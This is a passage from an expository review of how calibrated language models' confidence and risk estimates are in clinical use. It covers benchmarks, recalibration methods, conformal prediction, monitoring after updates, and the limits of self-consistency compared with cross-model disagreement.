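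### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

For many leading models, stated confidence and repetition are the only options, so most tests of them use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there.

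Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 83% of the time. Stating 83% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the worst score, 0.367.

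GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Some of the uncertainty in the test is also easy to spot, because a question about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day is obviously unanswerable. It is not obvious when a patient's record omits the decisive finding.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on finance tasks. On a short chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%. In a harder task, the models had to find evidence scattered through a folder of documents. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 71% on questions that required five linked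 look-ups, and Sánchez warns that a model's stated confidence can be the same whether it is right or wrong. A stated 98% can therefore be accurate for one model and task and far too high for another, and the only way to find out is to test the model on cases with known answers.

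## Correcting the probabilities with local patient data

A hospital that tests a language model on patients with known outcomes can use data from some of those patients to correct the model's probabilities. If the model gives a group of patients a 90% risk of sepsis and only 60% of them have it, software can replace 90% with 60% for later patients. This correction, called recalibration, changes only the model's output, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret.

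The hospital first runs the model on its own past patients, with the same prompt, settings and number of runs as in daily use, because a correction fitted to one prompt may not suit another. It then fits the correction on some of these patients and measures calibration on the rest. The correction also adapts to chance patterns in the patients used to fit it, so calibration measured on them would look better than it is. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of elderly patients with several long-term conditions, reserved 20% of its training data for this step. Testing on patients admitted later is more demanding than using a random split, because it also shows whether the correction still works over time.

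### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

Most corrections adjust the log odds of the stated risk, L = log(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides L by a single number T, chosen to minimise log loss on the labelled cases. When T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90% (9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), a stated 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. The temperature setting that controls random sampling uses the same arithmetic, but temperature scaling here changes only the reported probability.

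Adjusting this one parameter can greatly reduce calibration error. In Mariya's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English exam questions, but only 66% of those answers were correct. The best temperature, 8.7, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.39 to 0.07. On the Arabic questions, a temperature of 10.9 reduced it from 0.49 to 0.04. Across two models and both languages, temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the error.

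Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, has two parameters:

log odds of the corrected risk = a + bL.

The intercept a moves all risks up or down, and the slope b pulls them together or spreads them out. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T. A hospital can also fix b at 1 and fit only the intercept.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the correction. It sorts patients by stated risk and finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Wherever a group with a higher stated risk has a lower observed frequency than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both the same risk.

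The next table shows all four corrections applied to the second sepsis cohort, which has 50, 30 and 20 patients at stated risks of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Stated risk | Observed frequency | Intercept only | Temperature (T = 2.07) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 43% | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 87% | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| Average: 38% | 34% | 34% | 43% | 34% | 34% |

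Temperature scaling makes the average predicted risk less accurate here, because it pulls every prediction towards 50% and most patients do not have sepsis. It works well for exam questions, where the usual problem is overconfidence in the chosen answer. For clinical outcomes, predicted risks are often also too high or too low on average, and correcting that requires an intercept.

Sometimes recalibrating a model requires little more than changing the intercept. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes risk, applied Platt scaling with a slope of 1.005 and an intercept of −1.57, which lowered the average predicted risk from 21.3% to the observed 6.0%. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* found that language models also overestimated risk. On its test set, Gemini's predictions had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of −1.21, and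 GPT's had a slope of 0.89 and an intercept of −0.95. Multiplying Gemini's predicted odds by about 0.3 would have removed most of this error. A logistic regression in the same study had an intercept of −1.39, so the problem is not specific to language models.

### Why a correction cannot improve the ranking

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope never change how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may shift the AUROC slightly. All three methods give two patients with the same stated risk the same corrected risk, even if one is far sicker.

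If a model's predicted risks are unrelated to the outcome, as the token probabilities in Gao and colleagues' study nearly were, the best possible correction assigns every patient the same risk, equal to the event rate. Similarly, Sharma, Patel and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* that rescaling cannot correct an error that arose because the text lacked the relevant evidence.

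Rescaling may be enough where a simple classifier already separates the diagnoses well. Sharma and colleagues developed a method in which a language model writes imaginary case descriptions for each diagnosis and software compares them with the real case. On published case reports, it reached an ECE of 0.017 without labelled calibration cases. A much simpler classifier, which compares text embeddings and then applies one temperature fitted on 20% of the cases, reached 0.015. Sharma and colleagues recommend this classifier as a standard baseline, although their own method had the better Brier score once both had the same temperature correction.

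### How many local patients a correction needs

The number of patients with the outcome limits what a hospital can estimate. With 100 patients and an event rate of 10%, the standard error of the intercept is at least 1/√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.33 on the log-odds scale. The estimate for a true risk of 10% could then range from about 5% to 18%. With 500 patients, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%.

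Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested such corrections by simulation, where the true risk of every patient is known. The study covered conventional statistical models and neural networks pretrained on artificial tables, but no language models. In one typical scenario, with 500 patients to develop the model and an event rate of 10%, the average gap between predicted and true risk was 1.5 percentage points. Platt scaling on 100 further patients increased it to 3.5 points. With 500 patients for the correction, the gap stayed about the same or fell slightly, and it fell a lot only for models that were poor to begin with. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes.

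Correction could also make an already good model worse. For most models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, Platt scaling on 500 patients raised the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points. This problem seldom applies to a general language model, which nobody has fitted to the hospital's patients. Ebrahim's advice to use Platt scaling on at least 500 local patients when the population differs is therefore a sensible starting point.

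Other studies also suggest that isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, Platt scaling improved calibration in all three models of the main experiment. Isotonic regression still failed in four of five test rounds for each model, probably because it fitted noise. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* found that both methods worked for predicted risks up to about 50%, but isotonic regression was erratic at higher risks, where there were few patients.

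Platt scaling does not always succeed either. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal representations of small language models to judge answers to medical questions. Platt scaling reduced the classifiers' average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, but ECE fell below 0.05 for only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style.

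A hospital with only a few dozen labelled patients can instead put them in the prompt as examples. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B for three outcomes, including death within 30 days in sepsis. With as few as 10 examples, AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, and with fewer than 50, the language models on average beat conventional models trained on the same patients. Unlike correcting the output, adding examples to the prompt can change how the model ranks patients. But 10 or 50 patients are far too few to check whether the predicted risks are calibrated.

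### Building calibration into training

A developer with access to a model's weights can include calibration in the training objective. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did so for three small medical language models with roughly 110 to 350 million parameters. They first trained each model to predict an outcome from a patient's discharge summary. They then froze it and trained 32 small networks on its internal representations, using the average of their predictions, p̄, as the risk. The training loss for these networks has three parts:

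L_total = L_base + L_ind + L_coh.

L_base is the log loss of p̄ against the actual outcome, with different weights for patients with and without the event.

L_ind penalises confident errors in individual patients. Let a be the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened, which is p̄ if the patient had the outcome and 1 − p̄ if not. Let u be the entropy of p̄ divided by its maximum, so that u is 0 at a risk of 0% or 100% and 1 at 50%. Then

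L_ind = 0.5 × average of [−(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u)].

This is small when the model is certain and right, and large when it is certain and wrong.

L_coh compares each patient with similar ones. The software finds the 100 or 200 training patients with the closest representations and computes the share q who had the outcome. The loss is the average of w × [−q log p̄ − (1 − q) log(1 − p̄)], which pulls the patient's predicted risk p̄ towards q. The weight w is 0.01 times the normalised entropy of q, so it is largest when the neighbours' outcomes are evenly split. Wang and colleagues show that adding this term is equivalent to replacing the 0 or 1 label y with (y + wq) / (1 + w) and giving that patient slightly more weight.

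The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The results for death within 7 and 30 days of discharge are based on about 323,000 hospital stays, and those for the other three outcomes on 142,000. The table gives the results for BioGPT, the largest model, averaged over five test rounds. The last column gives the score from using the event rate as every patient's predicted probability.

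| Outcome | Event rate | AUROC, standard → CURA | Brier, standard | Brier, CURA | Brier, event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.852 → 0.892 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.881 → 0.890 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.621 → 0.641 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 2.50% | 0.579 → 0.584 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
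| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.587 → 0.594 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA had a better Brier score than standard training on all five outcomes. It also beat two common alternatives: averaging five separately trained classifiers and averaging ten runs with parts of the network switched off at random. For death within 7 days, adding only the L_ind term reduced the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.019, adding only L_coh reduced it to 0.023, and adding both reduced it to 0.015.

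Yet every CURA score in the table is worse than the score from predicting the event rate for every patient. For death within 7 days, the model's AUROC is 0.89, so it ranks patients by risk well, and its stated risks must be badly miscalibrated to score worse than a constant. The class weights are a likely cause. If each event counts w times as much as a non-event, the log loss is lowest when the stated odds are w times the true odds. L_ind may help partly by offsetting this. For a patient whose true and stated risk are both 10%, u is 0.47 but the expected value of 1 − a is 0.18, so L_ind pushes the stated risk down.

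Correcting the intercept on held-out patients could remove such inflation with little effort. Wang and colleagues did not compare CURA with temperature or Platt scaling, so their results do not show that it is better than a two-parameter correction.

They also report fewer cases of false reassurance on four of the five outcomes. They count a case when the patient had the outcome but the stated risk and u were both below 0.1. Because u depends only on the stated risk, both are below 0.1 only when the stated risk is below about 1.3%. A model can therefore do better on this measure by overstating risk.

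Models that state their confidence in words need a different kind of training. A developer can base the reward on the Brier score, giving 1 − (p − y)² for a stated risk p, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that models trained with rewards for accurate confidence can still favour a few high values. Wang and colleagues note that many other training methods depend on explanations written by experts or on a stronger model as teacher, and hospital records rarely contain such explanations. Even after training, a hospital should test the model's stated risks on its own patients and correct them if necessary.

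### Prediction sets, step by step

Split conformal prediction takes a different approach. It leaves the probabilities alone and produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as 90%, and set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training or correcting the model.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
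3. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cutoff. With 100 cases, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest score.
4. For a new patient, include every answer for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cutoff.

If the 91st score is 0.85, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survives", and one with a 30% risk gets "survives or dies".

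The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks if the patient comes from the same population as the 100 calibration cases. The chance that it is among the lowest 91 is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

That figure is an average over many possible calibration sets. With one set of 100 cases, the true coverage can easily lie anywhere between about 84% and 95%. The figure is also an average over patients. If coverage is 95% in the four-fifths of patients who are easy to predict and 70% in the rest, overall coverage is still 90%.

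A weak model can meet the coverage target by including nearly every option in its sets. Mariya tested conformal prediction in 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability, and average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all of them. With a 90% target, the sets contained 63% of the options for Qwen in English, 78% for Qwen in Arabic, and 86% and 89% for the weaker Jais model in English and Arabic. Randomly chosen sets would need to contain 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. Qwen narrowed 23% of the English questions to a single option, and Jais only 1%.

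Qwen's single-option sets were correct 87% of the time in English, slightly below the 90% target, and 78% of the time in Arabic. Sets that listed every option were correct by definition. Clinicians would be most inclined to act on single-option sets, but the 90% target is least reliable for those sets.

Coverage also depends on what counts as the true answer. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) compared the prediction sets from three image classifiers with four experts' labels for images of cervical smears. The sets often included categories that no expert had chosen or omitted ones that some had. Hagos and colleagues conclude that checking coverage alone overstates performance.

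### Conformal prediction of early death with GPT-4o

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, applied the method to patients with acute kidney failure in intensive care. They gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours and asked for a one-word answer, with "Yes" meaning the notes suggested the patient was at risk of dying in hospital. They ran each case 30 times and computed the scores from the token probabilities. Of 4,714 admissions, 19.3% ended in death, but the researchers removed most survivors to obtain 1,354 records with about equal numbers of deaths and survivals. They used half of these records for calibration and half for testing.

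GPT-4o on its own had an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. It answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died and for 87% of those who survived. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since a patient can be at risk of dying and still survive.

The sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, just above the target, but this coverage was 99.7% among patients who died and 81.1% among those who survived. In 67.1% of cases, the set contained both outcomes and so ruled out neither.

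The remaining sets were not much more useful. No set was empty, so every miss was a set that contained only the wrong outcome. The published percentages imply that 18.9% of survivors and 45.5% of patients who died received the set "dies", while only 1.2% of survivors received "survives". At the cohort's real death rate of 19.3%, only about 37% of patients with the set "dies" would die. Overall coverage would be about 85%, because four-fifths of the patients would be survivors, whose coverage is lower.

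A separate cutoff for each outcome would fix the imbalance in coverage, as Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest, but it would not add information that GPT-4o's probabilities lack. It would also make the sets for survivors larger and base each cutoff on fewer cases. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable cutoff, so every set would have to include that outcome.

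### How a correction expires

A correction remains valid only while the patients resemble those used to fit it. Suppose a hospital calibrates its sepsis model on a ward where 34% of patients have sepsis and then uses it on one where 10% do. If only the event rate has changed, Bayes' theorem gives the new risk:

new odds = stated odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)],

where π₁ is the old event rate and π₂ the new one. A calibrated 60% has odds of 1.5. The event rates have odds of 0.515 and 0.111, so the new odds are 1.5 × 0.111 / 0.515 = 0.32, which is a risk of about 24%. A doctor who still read 60% would overestimate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

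The formula assumes that only the event rate has changed, which is a strong condition. Patients with sepsis must look the same in the record on both wards, and so must patients without it. If the rate is lower because the second ward admits younger patients, and the model already takes age into account, its stated risks may already be correct. Applying the formula would then adjust for the age difference twice.

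Two of Ebrahim's real datasets fit the formula well. In a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used to develop the models died or were dependent, compared with 55% of those used to test them. The formula predicts a calibration intercept of −1.19, and the models' typical intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5. In the sepsis data, the outcome rate rose from 4.9% in the development patients to 19% in the test patients. The predicted intercept was 1.52, and the typical values were 1.2 to 1.5. The shift worsened calibration in every model. Platt scaling on 500 local patients reduced the average calibration error from about 21 percentage points to about 2 in the stroke data, and from about 13 to about 3 in the sepsis data.

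A model can still rank patients well in a new location but need a new intercept. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested, in Taiwan, a score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The calibration slope was 0.90, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercept was 0.71, so the true odds were about twice the predicted odds.

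### Differences between specialties

One correction for a whole hospital can also be wrong for individual departments. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties, with 106 to 372 questions in each. It compared several measures of answer confidence but applied no correction. Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers did best overall, but its performance varied by specialty and question type.

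DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration error in about half of the specialties. In paediatrics it was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which was about 85% accurate. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was often best at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, yet its calibration was among the worst. Platt scaling could help a model like that, because its confidence scores rank its answers well but are on the wrong scale.

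DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 31% of the speech-language pathology questions correctly, compared with 83% to 93% in the other ten specialties. None of the ten models exceeded 35% on these questions. Because all ten scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, the questions themselves may be faulty. Whatever the cause, a correction fitted to all specialties together would leave a model overconfident in this one unless its confidence fell as sharply as its accuracy.

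Testoni and Calixto also built prediction sets for three models in the six more common specialties. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, 90.1% for the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama's sets contained only 1.08 options on average, too few for a model that was wrong on more than a fifth of these questions. In a specialty with 145 questions, chance can move coverage by about five points, so a result such as OpenBioLLM's 86.2% in infectious diseases may be due to chance. Coverage varied more by subject in Mariya's results, from 78% to 96% for Qwen in Arabic.

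A hospital can fit a separate correction for each patient group, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) did with Platt scaling in every diagnosis group. This requires enough patients in each group. If a department has only 100 patients, it is usually better to use the hospital-wide correction, compare the department's average predicted risk with its event rate, and change only the intercept if the gap is too large to be due to chance.

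### Checking again after an update

A correction applies to one version of a model. When a vendor replaces the model, the old correction may shift the new one's predicted risks in the wrong direction. Changing a setting can also affect calibration. TabICLv2, one of the pretrained models in Ebrahim's simulation, has a default temperature of 0.9, which makes its probabilities slightly more extreme. With 3,000 development patients and an event rate of 10%, its calibration was acceptable in only 8% to 13% of samples. Changing the temperature to 1.0 raised this to between 62% and 71%. Such a change hardly affects how the model ranks patients, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss it.

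The safest arrangement is for the hospital to fix the model version in the contract and keep a set of labelled local cases. Before accepting an update, the hospital runs the new version on these cases, refits the correction on some of them and tests it on the others. It should add recent patients regularly so that the set continues to represent the population it treats.

Between updates, the hospital can compare the average stated risk with the event rate each month. With 100 patients and an event rate of 34%, chance alone can produce a gap of about nine percentage points, and with 400 patients about five. Small departments therefore have to combine several months of data. Outcomes such as death within 90 days also arrive late, so a fault that appears in January may not be visible until April.

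Statistical tests of calibration do not replace checking how far predicted probabilities are from observed rates. Ebrahim examined a rule that recalibrates a model when one test finds miscalibration and raises an alarm if a second test still finds it. The alarms were reliable, but among the cases that needed recalibration and then raised no alarm, only about half were adequately calibrated.

Successful treatment also complicates monitoring. If doctors treat high-risk patients early and prevent some cases of sepsis, the model will seem to have overestimated these patients' risk. Recalibrating on their outcomes would lower the predicted risk for later patients like them, who might then not get early treatment. The hospital needs to record who received early treatment so that it can distinguish this effect from a real fault in the model.

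Official guidance covers part of this work. According to Ebrahim, reporting guidance calls for calibration to be reported for every clinical prediction model. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* cites a 2025 US Food and Drug Administration document that discusses calibration and uncertainty among the considerations for evaluating higher-risk applications. Even when a developer reports excellent calibration in the study population, the hospital that buys the model may need a different intercept from the first day.

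## Why one model's own estimate is considered insufficient

Recalibration corrects a model's stated risks on average, but it cannot identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. The simplest way to look for these patients is to ask the model the same question again and see whether its answer changes. Several research groups now argue that this check misses the most dangerous errors and that a model's answers should be compared with those of other models.

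### The argument against self-agreement

The argument has three steps:

1. Repeating a question to one model measures only how settled that model's answer is, however many runs there are.
2. A model can be settled on an error. Its training text may repeat an outdated guideline so often that the model reproduces it in almost every run, as it would a well-established fact.
3. Ten identical answers can therefore be right or wrong, and agreement alone cannot reveal an error on which the model is settled.

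The argument applies to risk estimates as well as diagnoses. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, GPT-5's repeated estimates were almost identical but poorly calibrated.

How often a model repeats the same wrong answer has to be measured. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers per question and looked for errors that all fifteen shared. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but only 0.46 for the shared errors. The low figure is largely a result of how those errors were selected, because errors that never vary have the lowest possible entropy and can at best tie with correct answers. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is more informative.

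### How often settled answers are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants' questions overlapped, and each participant asked each of their questions 50 times. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases on this set, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of a participant's 50 runs on a question. That answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases (95% interval 40% to 56%).

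Agreement was still slightly informative. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall. The published figures imply that it was right 52% of the time when agreement was high and about a third of the time when it was lower. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had similar overall accuracy but reached 80% agreement less often (62% of entries), and was wrong in only 36% of those entries. Across all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

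Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content in only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini in 35%. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained. Repeated runs can reveal this bias only if the order of the options changes between them.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with recorded versions gave similar results. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of questions and an accuracy of 48%. A few questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which would make some correct answers count as errors.

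Newer Claude models showed a similar pattern in an exploratory check with ten runs on each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those (about 15 of 42). With so few questions, the true error rate could be anywhere from 23% to 51%. The equivalent rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus gave the most consistent answers of the three but was less accurate than Sonnet (58% against 63%). Both accuracies are far below the scores usually reported for leading models on this benchmark, so the error rates are a poor guide to how these models perform in ordinary use.

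The best medical evidence comes from *Unanimously Wrong* by Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), who sampled eight answers per exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted how often all eight agreed.

| Question set | Unanimous | Wrong among the unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
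| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The 79.0% figure comes from questions so hard that the model's accuracy was close to chance. But eight independent guesses would almost never all match, so the model consistently favored those wrong answers.

Such errors can mislead doctors. In a randomised trial that Wang and colleagues cite, physicians who saw incorrect suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, even though they had been trained to use AI.

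The study also shows that it matters when a system measures agreement. If the eight answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds, until they all agree. The error rate was 13.4% when the answers agreed in the first round and 58.2% when agreement took four rounds. First-round agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.677. The AUROC for final agreement was only 0.512, because the system keeps going until the answers to nearly every question agree. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore ask for the first-round vote.

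### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more uniform

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Althoubi isolated the effect of this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that everything else about the model stays the same. For each question, the measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

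where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If six of eight answers are wrong and five of the six are identical, C = (5 × 4) / (6 × 5), or 0.67.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions, with a median increase of 0.13. On GPQA Diamond, C rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Repeating a question is therefore less likely to reveal an error when the model uses reasoning.

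With reasoning, the share of questions on which most answers were wrong also fell, from 37% to 14%. Agreement among the answers remained a good signal of correctness over all questions. The entropy of the eight answers separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across eight models.

This is far more favourable than Ding's result, probably in part because the questions differed. Three of Althoubi's five sets were mathematics problems with open-ended answers, where two wrong answers seldom match by chance, whereas they often match when there are only four options. Clinical yes-or-no questions are the least favourable case, because each has only one possible wrong answer.

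### Comparing a model's answers with those of other models

If one model is settled on an error, models from other developers may give different answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a measure. Let s be the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. Within-model uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between two answers, r₁ and r₂, from the model under test:

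U_within = 1 − E[s(r₁, r₂)].

Total uncertainty compares an answer r from that model with an answer q from another model, and averages over the other models:

U_total = 1 − E[s(r, q)].

Between-model uncertainty is the difference:

U_between = U_total − U_within = E[s(r₁, r₂)] − E[s(r, q)].

Suppose the model under test always answers "pulmonary embolism". Of four other models, one also always answers "pulmonary embolism" and three always answer "pneumonia". Let s be 1 when two diagnoses match and 0 when they differ. U_within is then 0, so repeating the question to the first model alone would show no uncertainty. U_total is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and U_between is also 0.75.

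Hamidieh and colleagues call the within-model part aleatoric and the between-model part epistemic. These labels fit loosely, because within-model uncertainty describes how much the model's answers vary, which may have little to do with whether the patient's record contains enough information to determine the outcome. The within-model part also cancels out when the two parts are added, so the total is the average difference between this model's answers and the other models'.

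The measure was tested on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including trivia, mathematics, translation and summarization. Both methods used ten answers per question, but one took them all from a single model and the other took two from each of the five, so any improvement had to come from the variety of models. A larger language model judged which answers were correct.

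Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than within-model uncertainty on every task. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The gains were smaller on mathematics tasks and tasks where several answers could be right. As expected, among the 5% of answers with the least within-model variation, between-model uncertainty was higher for the wrong answers than for the right ones.

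The practical benefit was smaller than one would expect from the AUROC. When a system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy was 66.2% with the within-model measure and 69.2% with the total. On TriviaQA the figures were 69.0% and 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using the total lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

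Larger models also benefited. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the tasks was clinical. The measure works best when a question has one right answer that models phrase in similar ways, which may be true of many diagnoses. When several treatment plans are acceptable, models could disagree without any of them being wrong.

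A cheaper method has a second model read the first model's answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take the probability p_t that the second model assigns to each of the answer's T tokens and compute

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

A high perplexity means that the second model assigned the answer a low probability. If it gives the three tokens of a drug dose probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the perplexity is about 5. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1.

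On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct did little better than chance (0.52).

On trivia questions without a supporting text, however, the first model's own entropy did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting text, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to errors the two models share.

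### Challenging a unanimous answer with evidence

A hospital can also challenge a settled answer without a second model to answer the question. *Unanimously Wrong* introduces a system called ProbeGuard, which does this in three steps whenever all eight answers agree:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight medical documents.
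3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The instruction tells it to take the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

The consensus has flipped if most of the new answers no longer match the original. On MedQA, 14.0% of wrong consensus answers flipped, compared with 4.2% of correct ones. Across three question sets, the rates ranged from 14.0% to 26.5% for wrong answers and from 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones.

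Control experiments showed that the documents caused the difference. The same instruction without documents flipped no answers. Irrelevant documents flipped 1.0% of wrong answers and 0.2% of correct ones. The counter-evidence with a neutral instruction flipped 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of correct ones.

A flip is a useful warning, but most wrong answers do not flip. On MedQA, about 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers flipped, along with about 27 of the 646 correct ones. Roughly a third of the flipped answers were therefore wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. Sending only the flipped cases to a doctor would have lowered the error rate among the remaining answers from 13.4% to about 12%.

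ProbeGuard counts how many of the eight new answers keep the original choice and checks whether the eight original explanations support one another. For the second check, a classifier estimates the probability e_ij that the conclusion of explanation i implies that of explanation j. The score is the smaller of e_ij and e_ji, averaged over all pairs. The idea is that answers based on knowledge should cite the same mechanism, while answers based on a shared error may each give a different justification.

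The table compares these scores with other signals from the same model on the 746 unanimous MedQA questions.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement between answers (always 8 of 8) | 0.50 |
| Mutual support among the explanations | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.599 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.602 |
| Answers kept after counter-evidence | 0.642 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.680 |
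| Explanations and counter-evidence combined | 0.685 |
| Explanations, counter-evidence and log-probability combined | 0.730 |

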